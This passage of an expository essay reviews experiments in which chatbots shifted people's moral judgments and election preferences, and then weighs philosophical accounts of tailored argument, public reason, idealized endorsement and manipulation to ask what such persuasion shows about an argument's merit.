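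All participants then rated eleven policies that their local government might introduce, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty, a ban on most private gun ownership, and compulsory organ donation (a much stricter rule than presumed consent). Neither chatbot had discussed any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated each chatbot's indirect effect on views of the policies, meaning the effect that came through changes in the moral score the chatbot was meant to raise.

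The indirect effect of the rule-based chatbot was negative for every policy. It reduced agreement by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale for abortion, 0.44 for vaccination and 0.43 for organ donation. The effect on intentions to vote for a policy was statistically significant for all eleven policies, and the effect on agreement was significant for all but the death penalty, though several of the intervals only just exclude zero. None of the consequence-based chatbot's indirect effects was significant.

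These estimates are less certain than the effects on the dilemmas. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, but not people's moral scores, so something else about people with high rule scores might explain their opposition to the policies. An indirect effect also leaves out any other way the conversations affected people's views.

The pattern doesn't follow party lines, because it includes opposition to both abortion rights and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues had predicted it because they expected people who think in terms of rules to be wary of endorsing something that might break one, and so to tend to prefer existing arrangements. Every policy on the list was new, so this caution always favored opposition. If the explanation is right, a chatbot could win more opposition to a policy than support for it because opposing it feels safer, even if the policy is good.

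### A push toward the middle

Lyu and colleagues' experiments randomly assigned the direction in which a chatbot pushed each person. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) based the direction on what the person already thought.

The researchers recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data, leaving 53. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven of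 the participants rated all eight scenarios again about two weeks later.

The chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. If a person's first rating was below 5, the chatbot was instructed to raise it by bringing up considerations such as foreseeable harm, and if it was above 5, to lower it by bringing up mitigating factors such as pressure on the person who acted. The chatbot chose a direction at random only when the first rating was exactly 5.

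The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who had scenarios in both directions and completed the follow-up.

| Scenarios | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Teng and colleagues conclude that short conversations can shift moral judgments in either direction, and that the shifts last at least two weeks.

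Ratings would tend to move in the same directions even without persuasion. Suppose a participant's rating of the teacher varies from day to day between 3 and 7 and averages 5. If she happens to give a 3 today, her next rating will probably be higher. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average. The chatbot always argued for raising low ratings and lowering high ones, so regression would look like successful persuasion in both directions.

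The neutral scenarios in the table don't rule this out. Some had high first ratings and others low, so falls among the high ones and rises among the low ones could cancel out and leave the average flat. The researchers also calculated an overall persuasion index, which has a similar weakness. It counts any movement toward the middle as a success for scenarios the chatbot discussed, but lets rises and falls cancel out for the neutral ones.

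Teng and colleagues recognized the problem and ran further analyses that separated the neutral scenarios with high first ratings from those with low ones. Right after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly more when the chatbot discussed the act than when it talked about something else, in both the stricter direction (P = 0.008) and the lenient one (P = 0.045). The matched neutral ratings had not changed significantly. This is reasonable evidence that the immediate shifts were not simply regression to the mean.

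Still, a person who has spent five minutes talking about cats may just repeat her earlier rating. Someone who has spent the same time discussing the teacher is more likely to reconsider, and her new rating can move toward the middle even if nobody argues for that. To separate persuasion from reconsideration, a study would need a chatbot that discussed the same act without arguing for either side.

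The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. To establish one, the researchers needed to compare the total change from the first rating to the last with the change in neutral scenarios that started equally high or low. They reported only the change between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. Over that period, the high neutral ratings fell significantly (P = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persistence, but the fall in the neutral ratings also removed at least some of the difference that the chatbot had made.

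In the stricter direction, low neutral ratings rose too, and the difference between the two changes wasn't significant (P = 0.12). A lasting effect is more plausible here because the immediate rise was larger, but this comparison used only about 20 people. The researchers also say that the ratings the chatbot had raised decreased further by the follow-up, but the averages they report went up.

The reported effect sizes are also unreliable. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results. Another, 0.181, appears beside a test result that would normally correspond to about 0.49. For the immediate shifts, Teng and colleagues report 1.58 standard deviations in the stricter direction and 0.74 in the lenient one, but dividing the changes by the typical spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 and 0.45. Effect sizes for repeated ratings can be calculated in several ways, so the changes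 in points are safer to use.

Even if the chatbot caused all of the shifts, they would not show that it can win agreement for opposite verdicts. Someone whose rating of the teacher's act rises from 2 to 4 and someone whose rating falls from 8 to 6 have both moved toward 5. If 5 is about right, both have improved. Following its instructions, the chatbot raised the harms with people who seemed to make little of them and the excuses with people who judged harshly, as a good adviser might.

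### Rival candidates

In much larger experiments on elections, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned chatbots to argue for one or the other of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. People rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation. The design is close to what a comparison of opposite verdicts needs, although a choice between candidates isn't purely a moral verdict.

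In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). The Harris chatbot raised the share of its listeners who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4. Chance could easily explain the gap between those two increases. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on preferences remained a month later.

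The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where some chatbots had the usual instructions and others had to avoid facts and evidence. The table shows the average movement toward the chatbot's candidate, in points, with 95% intervals.

| Country | Chatbot's candidate | Usual instructions | No facts or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Carney | 4.6 (2.7 to 6.4) | 2.0 (0.2 to 3.9) |
| Canada | Poilievre | 5.2 (3.4 to 7.0) | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
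| Poland | Trzaskowski | 5.2 (2.7 to 7.8) | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 5.2 (2.9 to 7.5) | 0.4 (−1.2 to 2.0) |

The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in these countries. Each chatbot with the usual instructions moved its listeners about 5 points on average, including those who already preferred its candidate. The rival chatbots moved people in opposite directions, so the two groups ended up about 10 points apart.

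Regression to the mean can't explain that gap, because people were assigned to the groups at random and it would affect both groups equally. It can still distort results for people selected by their first answer. Lin and colleagues report that the chatbot for Nawrocki, when it avoided facts, caused his own supporters to move 3.3 points toward his opponent. But many strong supporters start near the end of the scale and have little room to move except toward the opponent, so the chatbot may not have caused some of that shift.

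The Polish experiment also tested tailoring. Most of the chatbots adapted their arguments to people's stated preferences, but some gave everyone a non-personalized case. The gap between people who heard opposite sides was 9.9 points with personalization and about 8.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Avoiding facts reduced the gap by 7.7 points. The chatbots' success in winning people over to either candidate therefore depended much more on facts and evidence than on personalization.

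Vargiu and Nai report that most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but that chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In Canada and Poland, those chatbots still moved people about as far as their rivals did when both made factual claims, so listeners apparently penalized the less accurate side little, if at all. But David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

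Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. If they discounted its arguments for that reason, they didn't discount them enough to stop chatbots on either side from succeeding.

### When one side wins more

Lin and colleagues found a less even result when they tested arguments about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. A chatbot that argued for the measure moved strong opponents 14.8 points toward it, compared with a control group. A chatbot that argued against it moved strong supporters 5.6 points away. The difference of about 9 points is on the edge of statistical significance (P ≈ 0.05).

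One explanation is that the arguments for legalization are better. But the people who heard the two cases also differed. Opponents may have known less about the measure, so more of what they heard was new, while supporters may already have considered the usual objections. The researchers did randomly assign the 193 people without a strong opinion to one case or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. But they had no control group for these people, so nobody can tell how much each case contributed to the gap.

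In the American election experiment, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. A smaller movement of Harris voters toward Trump wouldn't show that Harris had the better case, because the two groups may respond differently to any chatbot. Vargiu and Nai also suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have. A model with more or better material about one candidate could argue more effectively for that candidate, whatever the candidate's merits.

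An advantage for one side is therefore only weak evidence that that side is right. The evidence would be stronger if the advantage appeared among people who began undecided, with different models, and whether the proposal was to change a policy or to keep it.

### What success in both directions implies

A researcher who had run only the pro-Carney half of the Canadian experiment would have seen people move 4.6 points toward Carney after hearing good-quality arguments for him. She might have taken this as a sign that he was the better choice. The other half would have given her the same reason to favor Poilievre. Neither shift alone shows which candidate deserves support, and people's agreement with a moral verdict after a one-sided argument doesn't by itself show that the verdict is right.

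Merit can still influence agreement when a chatbot wins people over to opposite verdicts. Suppose the better verdict gains 6 points when a chatbot argues for it and the worse one gains 4. Merit then accounts for 2 of the 6 points. In Canada, Poilievre's gain was 0.6 points larger than Carney's, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. A 2-point advantage for either candidate would fit these data, so even an experiment with more than 1,500 people could miss a fairly large influence of merit.

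Researchers also tend to choose questions on which merit would be hard to detect. Teng and colleagues selected scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction. Philosophers have long disagreed about dilemmas in which rules and consequences conflict, and some of these dilemmas may have no single right answer. If pushing the stranger and refusing to push him are equally defensible, people who accept a good argument for either haven't made a mistake, and there is no better verdict for their agreement to favor.

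Merit should matter more on questions with a clear answer, but none of these studies tested a chatbot that argued for the wrong side of one. In half of Lyu and colleagues' dilemmas, the harmful act had a poor outcome, so both rules and consequences counted against it, and neither chatbot had a principled reason to defend it. A third version of GPT-4o, told to defend the harm in those ten dilemmas, might have persuaded hardly anyone. Wise and colleagues' defense-spending chatbots don't fill this gap, since reasonable people also disagree about military budgets. Each listener in these experiments also heard only one side, so the results don't show whether people would recognize the better argument in a debate between two models.

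## When an argument from the listener's own values is a good one

The chatbots in these experiments persuaded people of opposite verdicts, which casts doubt on agreement as a test of an argument's merit but doesn't show that any particular argument was bad. Anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to start from something that person already accepts, and tailoring an argument means doing this deliberately. People argued this way long before chatbots, and philosophers have considered what such an argument can prove and what the speaker owes the listener.

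### Locke's ad hominem argument

Most people now use "ad hominem" for an attack on an opponent. *Arguments about Arguments* (2005) quotes C. L. Hamblin's description of this textbook sense, in which someone argues a case by examining the motives or background of the people on either side rather than the merits of the case. John Locke, writing in the late seventeenth century, used the term for the more respectable practice of pressing someone with the consequences of principles he already held or points he had conceded.

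Suppose a man opposes presumed consent because he thinks the state may never touch a dead body without the person's prior permission, but accepts that coroners may order post-mortem examinations. Someone arguing ad hominem in Locke's sense would tell him he can't keep both views.

Locke listed arguing from the listener's own views among four ways people try to win assent. The others are citing respected authorities, so that disagreeing seems immodest; challenging an opponent to accept a proof or produce a better one; and offering proofs drawn from knowledge or probability. Locke thought only the last teaches anyone anything. He observed that someone can show me I am wrong without being right himself. Hearing that my views conflict may make me readier to accept the truth, but it doesn't tell me what the truth is.

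The man in the example could resolve his conflict either by accepting presumed consent or by turning against coroners' examinations. If he accepts presumed consent, his agreement shows which of his two views he was more willing to give up. That is worth knowing, and he may be more consistent than before, but he may have given up the better view.

In *The Unethical Ad Hominem*, Longaker studies Locke's public debates about religious toleration and finds that Locke tolerated arguments from an opponent's concessions. Locke's ethical objection was to guilt by association, which he saw as a threat to tolerant debate.

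### Reasoning from conjecture

The political philosopher John Rawls described a modern version of the practice, which he called reasoning from conjecture, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*. Citizens of a democracy hold many religions and philosophies, and some doubt that their own allows them to support a constitution that gives everyone equal liberty. Someone who doesn't share their beliefs can reason from what he takes those beliefs to be and try to show that they allow support for such a constitution. For example, he might suggest to believers that they could consistently see toleration as a limit God has set on human liberty, though he doesn't assert this himself.

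Rawls also required the argument to be sincere and not manipulative. The speaker must explain openly what he is trying to do and say that he does not assert the premises. He must aim to clear up what he takes to be a misunderstanding, which may be partly his own.

Rawls meant conjecture to help people endorse a reasonable political conception of justice, not to win support for a particular law, so using it to argue for presumed consent goes beyond the use he intended. He also did not count it as public reasoning, in which a speaker argues from premises that he accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept.

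Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops conjecture as a way to reason with citizens whose wider beliefs lead them to oppose public reason. Schwartzman answers three objections: that conjecture is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that an outsider lacks the authority to interpret someone else's doctrine. Rawls's rule of disclosure answers much of the insincerity objection, because a speaker who admits that she rejects the premises isn't pretending to believe them. But to argue honestly, she must also think that the conclusion follows from them.

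*Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, by Stevens and Clayton, discusses Baldwin Wong's view, which adds a condition of open-mindedness. Besides disclosing her beliefs and intentions, the speaker must be willing to revise her own position in light of the discussion. Wong's example is Bernie Sanders's 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders described himself as a secularized Jew and then used passages from the New Testament to argue that Christians should regard income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time.

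A chatbot could easily make the disclosures by telling a listener that it is arguing from the concern for purity she expressed earlier, and that it isn't claiming purity should decide the matter. The open-mindedness condition is harder to meet if an experimenter or a campaign has told the chatbot to win agreement for a fixed verdict, because nothing the listener says can change what it argues for. GPT-4o was in this position when it argued for transgender rights in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment. A chatbot asked for advice could follow the argument to whichever verdict the user's values support.

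Stevens and Clayton accept that these conditions describe sincere conjecture, but they doubt that sincerity is enough to persuade. Believers may still see an honest outsider as biased, or as arrogant for telling them what their own faith means. Admitting that she doesn't share their beliefs can make her look less sincere, and they may doubt that she understands the faith at all. Stevens and Clayton think fellow believers are usually better placed to make the case. Schwartzman replies that an outsider can answer doubts about her understanding by showing how carefully she has studied the faith. If believers insist that no outsider could ever understand it, he thinks the faith is hardly a suitable basis for public power.

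Stevens and Clayton are mainly interested in which speakers can change minds. But a little suspicion may help someone who wants to use a listener's agreement as evidence. A listener who knows that the speaker rejects the premises has a reason to check whether the conclusion follows, and her agreement is stronger evidence if she checks.

### Reasons and what a person cares about

A claim by the philosopher Bernard Williams seems to give tailoring a much larger role. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates her. Her existing motivations include her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional tendencies and ways of evaluating things.

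Deliberation can correct the listener's mistakes and lead her to conclusions far from her starting views. In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He is motivated to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has no reason to, because his motivation depends on a false belief. Deliberation can also include imagining an outcome more clearly or finding a way to satisfy two aims that seemed to conflict. Williams required only that, for a person to have a reason, some sound deliberation could connect it to something she cares about.

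If he is right, a speaker who gives everyone the same argument may give some listeners no reason at all. If a woman cares about bodily freedom and very little about community, the claim that presumed consent expresses what neighbours owe each other gives her no reason to support it. The speaker has to connect the policy to something she does care about, or accept that there is no connection. On this view, a tailored argument can be the only honest way to tell someone what reasons she has.

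The main reply is that a reason can apply to a person even if she fails to respond to it. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife cruelly and cares about nothing that would lead him to stop. Most people would say that her suffering gives him a reason to stop, and that his failure to see it is part of what is wrong with him. John McDowell argued that such a man might come to see the reason through something more like a conversion than a deduction from his present motives, and that he would already see it if he had been brought up better. Christine Korsgaard accepted that reasons must be able to motivate a rational person, but pointed out that this does not limit what rationality requires. If reasoning well is enough to make anyone care about other people's suffering, the cruel man has a reason to stop on Williams's own terms.

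Williams's claim is also about what a person has reason to do, and he was willing to call the man cruel and brutal. So even if he was right, a connection with a listener's values shows at most that she has a reason to support presumed consent, not that a country would be right to adopt it.

### Sharing a rule without sharing the reasons

Political philosophers have argued for decades over a version of the organ donation example, asking what makes it legitimate for a state to impose a law on people who disagree about morality and religion. In the tradition of public reason, the state must be able to justify its laws to each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* notes that this demand depends on the assumption that people disagree deeply even when they reason normally in fairly good conditions. Without that assumption, it would be hard to see why principles must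 be acceptable to others and not just true.

Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, distinguishes two accounts of this justification. On the consensus account, only shared reasons can justify a law. On the convergence account, which he and Gerald Gaus defend, each citizen can accept the law for her own reasons, including religious reasons that her neighbour does not share.

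The consensus account is less strict than it sounds. Jonathan Quong, one of its defenders, distinguishes a strong version, in which everyone accepts a law for the same reason, from a weak version, which allows different reasons as long as everyone can assess them by common standards. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* gives the example of one official who favours a basic income because it promotes political equality and another who doubts that it would. Both think political equality matters, so they can argue about whether a basic income promotes it. Badano and Bonotti report in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* that Vallier later divided the field further, into approaches that require reasons to be shareable, accessible or merely intelligible to others. They defend accessibility, the middle position.

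Gaus gives an example that is close to tailoring. He thinks virtue theory is mistaken as an account of social morality, but that his colleagues who believe in it have good grounds. When he and one of them discuss rules about property, he points out that her theory favours one rule over another. He argues that he has not deceived or manipulated her, because he is treating her as a free person with well-grounded beliefs of her own.

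Quong has two main objections to reasons of this kind. The first is that justification should be different from rhetoric, so speakers should look for policies that each citizen has good reason to support, not just for agreement. The second is that it is disrespectful for speakers to offer arguments they believe are invalid, or believe the listener has no good reason to accept. Quong also argues that Gaus has to assume a moderate relativism, on which conflicting systems of belief can each be justified for the people who hold them, and that many reasonable citizens reject this.

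*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* defends Quong's conclusion but not his charge of relativism. A citizen can think that her neighbour's religion is false and still see that it gives him grounds for supporting a welfare policy. The paper argues instead that citizens own political power together and officials hold it in trust for them, so officials must give reasons that all citizens can assess. It adds that admitting one's real beliefs doesn't solve the problem, since someone can be honest and still be disrespectful or manipulative.

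The argument from trusteeship still allows tailoring in private discussion, where, according to the paper, thinking on another person's behalf is respectful. When one user asks a chatbot about organ donation, the exchange is much like a private discussion. But a government that used a chatbot to win support for presumed consent, one citizen at a time, would be exercising the kind of power that worries consensus theorists. However, Rawls allowed people to bring religious and philosophical arguments into public debate if they also gave adequate political reasons in due course. Under his rule, the chatbot could tailor its arguments as long as the government published a case for the policy that everyone could examine.

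### Three listeners with incompatible premises

Suppose the three listeners from the earlier example all accept presumed consent, but from conflicting premises. One thinks that a law is right if it minimises suffering. Another thinks that the state may use a person's organs only if she could easily have refused. The third thinks that people owe their organs to their neighbours, so that allowing refusals is a concession to the selfish. They can't all be right about why the policy is justified. Their agreement may show that the policy can be justified from each of their premises, or only that the model was able to persuade all three.

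If all three moral outlooks really support the policy, the conflict between them strengthens the case for it. Suppose someone thinks the outlook based on suffering has a 40% chance of being right, the one based on liberty 35%, and the one based on community 25%. If all three support presumed consent once all their implications are clear, she can accept the policy without knowing which outlook is right. But suppose the model picked one favourable argument from each outlook and ignored the rest, and only the outlook based on suffering supports the policy overall. The policy then has a 40% chance of being right, although all three listeners endorsed it.

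The listeners' endorsements look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find the best argument against presumed consent within each outlook and see whether the listener still accepts the policy after hearing it. There is reason to expect that some will not, since the earlier table has arguments for and against the policy based on each of the three values.

The three arguments may also depend on the same factual claim. If the model gave everyone the same inflated figure for how many transplants the law would make possible, the listeners' different moral starting points would not correct it.

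Convergence theorists don't claim that agreement from different premises shows a law to be morally correct. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* explains that, on their view, a reason can be rational for a person because it seems sound after she properly evaluates what she knows, even if it isn't sound. All three listeners could rationally accept the policy on the basis of bad arguments. Rawls similarly wrote that when citizens vote in the spirit of public reason, the resulting law is legitimate, but not necessarily true or correct.

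According to *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, political liberals agree that justification requires only that citizens have reasons they could in principle accept under some degree of idealization. It therefore doesn't depend on what people currently think. A listener may refuse presumed consent after a conversation despite having sufficient reason to accept it, or agree to it without having sufficient reason.

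Such agreement can also be less stable than it looks. Suppose the legislature proposes to give people who opt out lower priority on the waiting list for organs. The third listener may welcome this, while the listener who cares about easy refusal may withdraw her support. They supported the original law for different reasons, so they may disagree when it changes. This matters less to a government that needs a workable compromise than to someone who hoped the agreement revealed a moral truth.

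### A valid argument from one value

A model might tell a listener who cares most about suffering that a country should adopt whichever organ donation law relieves the most suffering, that presumed consent relieves the most, and that the country should therefore adopt it. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But the first premise is stronger than her belief that suffering matters most, because it treats suffering as the only thing that matters. If the model weakens the premise to match her belief, the conclusion weakens too, and the argument shows only that there is some reason to adopt presumed consent.

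The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* makes a similar point about a programme to reduce poverty. People may be able to justify the programme by appealing to a shared commitment to justice, but not if other programmes would reduce poverty more effectively.

Suppose the listener also cares about liberty and community, and that there is a third option besides presumed consent and the present system, in which donors must sign up. The state could require every adult to say yes or no to donating, for example when renewing a driving licence. The numbers in the table are invented. Each score shows how much better or worse a law is than the present one on a single value, and the total weights the scores by how much she cares about each value.

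| Law | Suffering (0.5) | Liberty (0.3) | Community (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors must sign up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Presumed consent | +3 | −3 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Everyone must answer yes or no | +2 | −1 | 0 | +0.7 |

Presumed consent is the best law for relieving suffering, and it also scores higher than the present law when all her values count, so it would be correct to argue that it fits her values better than the present law does. But required answer fits them better still, and she wouldn't learn this from a model that compared only those two laws. The result also depends on how she weighs her values. If she gave suffering and liberty 0.4 each, presumed consent would score −0.2, below the present law as well as required answer.

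In practice, people may not be willing to trade one value against another. Some people think that no number of lives saved could justify taking an organ without permission, and for them that objection alone settles the matter. A questionnaire score for a person's highest-ranked value won't reveal this, which is a good reason for a model to ask about her other values before it gives a verdict.

Even an argument that considered all her values and every available law would show only which law suits her best. To show that the law is right, the model would also need to defend her values and the weight she gives each one. It could start by working out what else they imply. If she gives suffering so much weight that her principle would allow hospitals to take organs from people who had refused, she may decide that the principle is too simple. Locke's kind of argument is useful here because the listener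 can respond by revising her premises, though a model whose only goal is her agreement has no reason to tell her so.

### When endorsement helps make a verdict right

How much any of this shows about an argument's merit depends on what makes a moral verdict right. Many philosophers think moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they're correct, presumed consent could be wrong even if every well-informed person endorsed it, and their endorsement would be at most evidence that the policy is right.

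Other philosophers think that rightness depends on what someone would endorse under ideal conditions. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them all vividly. The observer is consistent and has no personal stake or particular attachments, but is otherwise a normal human being.

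David Lewis's 1989 account of value relies less on an impartial stranger. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it. He used "we" to mean people like the speaker, so he left open whether everyone would value the same things.

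In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual situation. This ideal adviser has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent as possible. Smith thought that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, and that moral facts depend on this convergence.

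In each of these theories, what counts is whether the listener, or an ideal observer, would endorse the verdict under the stated conditions. Her actual agreement in a chat doesn't make the verdict right, but it is some evidence of what that endorsement would be, and better evidence if the conversation brought her closer to those conditions. Tailoring can therefore help or hinder, depending on what the model changes.

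All of these theories require the listener to have the relevant facts, so leaving out those that would put her off can't be part of the ideal. Firth's observer couldn't be misled in this way, because she already knows whatever a speaker might omit and has no special attachments for him to appeal to.

Tailored explanations are easier to defend. A real person can't take in every fact at once, let alone imagine each one vividly. A listener whose brother died waiting for a kidney may understand what the waiting list is like but not why a stranger would fear that doctors might act on consent he never gave. Another listener may understand that fear but not the wait. A model that used what it knew about each listener to fill these gaps would have to tell them different things, and this would bring both closer to Lewis's full acquaintance. It would often have to explain values the listener doesn't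 share, whereas a persuader would appeal to those she already holds.

### Different routes to different endpoints

Full information might settle the matter if it always led a person to the same conclusion. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati and David Sobel questioned whether it does. They were writing about theories that define what is good for a person as what she would want if fully informed, but the objection applies equally to theories of what is right.

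To judge between two kinds of life, a person may need to know what each is like to live. Sobel pointed out that living one can change how she experiences the other. Someone who has spent years in luxury won't experience a simple life as someone who has known nothing else would. Letting her forget each life before she tries the next doesn't remove the difficulty, because she must then remember and compare them all, and the shock of doing so may affect her judgment. Rosati argued that a person's character limits what she can appreciate, and that acquiring full information could change her character in different ways depending on how she acquired it. There might be many fully informed versions of her, who want different things and have different claims to speak for her.

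David Velleman raised a related problem about wording. A person can represent the same fact in words or pictures, and from different points of view, and each representation may move her differently. So telling her all the facts doesn't determine how she will respond.

The order of the arguments alone can change a listener's conclusion. Suppose, as a simple model, that she starts undecided, at 0. The argument for presumed consent, about the waiting list, is worth +2, and the argument against it, about the state reading silence as permission, is worth −2. She gives full weight to the first argument she hears but half weight to the second, because it goes against the view she has already formed. She ends at +1 if she hears the argument for presumed consent first, and at −1 if she hears the argument against it first. Either way, she can honestly say that she considered both sides.

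Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, concludes more broadly that a person can't always settle what to value by trying to approximate her ideal self. There are many ways to idealize her, and she has to decide which to trust. At some point, he thinks, she has to help create her ideal self, often before any idealization has happened. A listener who accepts presumed consent might then be partly deciding what kind of person to be. If so, it would be odd to ask whether she had detected the right answer when she endorsed it, and the model that chose the order of the arguments would have a large part in her decision.

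Defenders of idealized theories can reply that order effects are failures of reasoning. In the small model, the listener's mistake is giving the second argument half weight, and an ideally rational listener would end at 0 whichever argument came first. Smith can say the same about many of the differences that worry Rosati and Sobel. This reply works well for simple biases, but less well when an experience changes what a person is able to appreciate, because neither version of her, before or after the experience, has made a mistake that the other could point out. Nobody can check Smith's prediction that fully rational people would converge, either.

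A more modest reply is to call a verdict right only if a person would endorse it by every acceptable route. If the routes lead to different verdicts, either there is no single right answer or more than one verdict is permissible. Researchers could look for such cases with experiments in which a model argues for opposite verdicts. If the same people would accept either verdict even after full consideration, neither would be uniquely right for them.

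The objection from path dependence requires that people's views would still differ after they had heard everything from both chatbots. The existing experiments come nowhere near establishing this, since each person in Lyu and colleagues' experiments talked with at most one of the two.

Rosati herself responded by adding a second requirement. A person's wanting something under certain ideal conditions isn't enough. She must also, when thinking clearly in ordinary life, regard what she would want under those conditions as relevant to her choice. This suggests a way to decide which kinds of tailoring are acceptable without first describing a perfect observer. If a listener learned that the model had explained the waiting list in terms of her brother's illness to help her understand it better, she might well be glad. But if she learned that it had put the waiting list first because people with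 her questionnaire scores rarely change their minds after hearing it, she would have good reason to reconsider her answer.

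## When tailoring becomes manipulation

A listener may regard the same opening about the waiting list as helpful or manipulative, depending on why the model chose it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so their accounts lead to different conclusions about tailored moral arguments.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to a person's power to decide, and a coercer takes away her acceptable alternatives. A manipulator steers her decision without her noticing, by exploiting weaknesses in how she thinks or feels. One of their cases is a leaked Facebook document that, according to an Australian newspaper, described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure. Facebook replied that the features were not meant for targeting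 advertisements. Such an advertisement could be true and still manipulative, since Susser and colleagues don't think manipulation requires false beliefs. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards they should meet (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if she dwells on something that matters less to her choice. Noggle's 2025 version also covers nagging and other pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their own better judgment.

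Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator must be trying to produce a state that he himself regards as faulty. For others, it matters only whether the state really is faulty. Their version is easier to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has to establish what the chatbot regards as faulty.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The father wants her to feel guilty, and she cancels the trip even though she can see what he is doing. Klenk also objects that defining manipulation as successfully hidden influence makes it depend on whether the victim notices. Under that definition, a car salesman who appealed to a customer's pride would not have been manipulating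 her if she saw through it.

On Klenk's account, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method reveals any reasons she may have for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he switches to "indifference", because "carelessness" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. He doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents often permissibly influence young children in this way.

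El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion and manipulation for text that models write. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice because one conversation often contains both.

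They see little inherent harm in personalization. They count it as rational persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work. Some tailoring is even necessary, because they deny that an argument is rational persuasion if the listener can't understand its language or technical vocabulary. They worry instead that personalization makes manipulative techniques more effective, for example when a model uses fear on someone prone to anxiety.

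### A good reason and a missing one

Suppose a model tells the listener who cares most about liberty that she can opt out of presumed consent. The statement is true and relevant, and the model chose it because of her questionnaire answers. This is rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. She may not know how the model chose the statement, but the choice doesn't exploit a weakness, because caring about liberty isn't one. The statement also doesn't give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion, so it isn't manipulation on Noggle's account.

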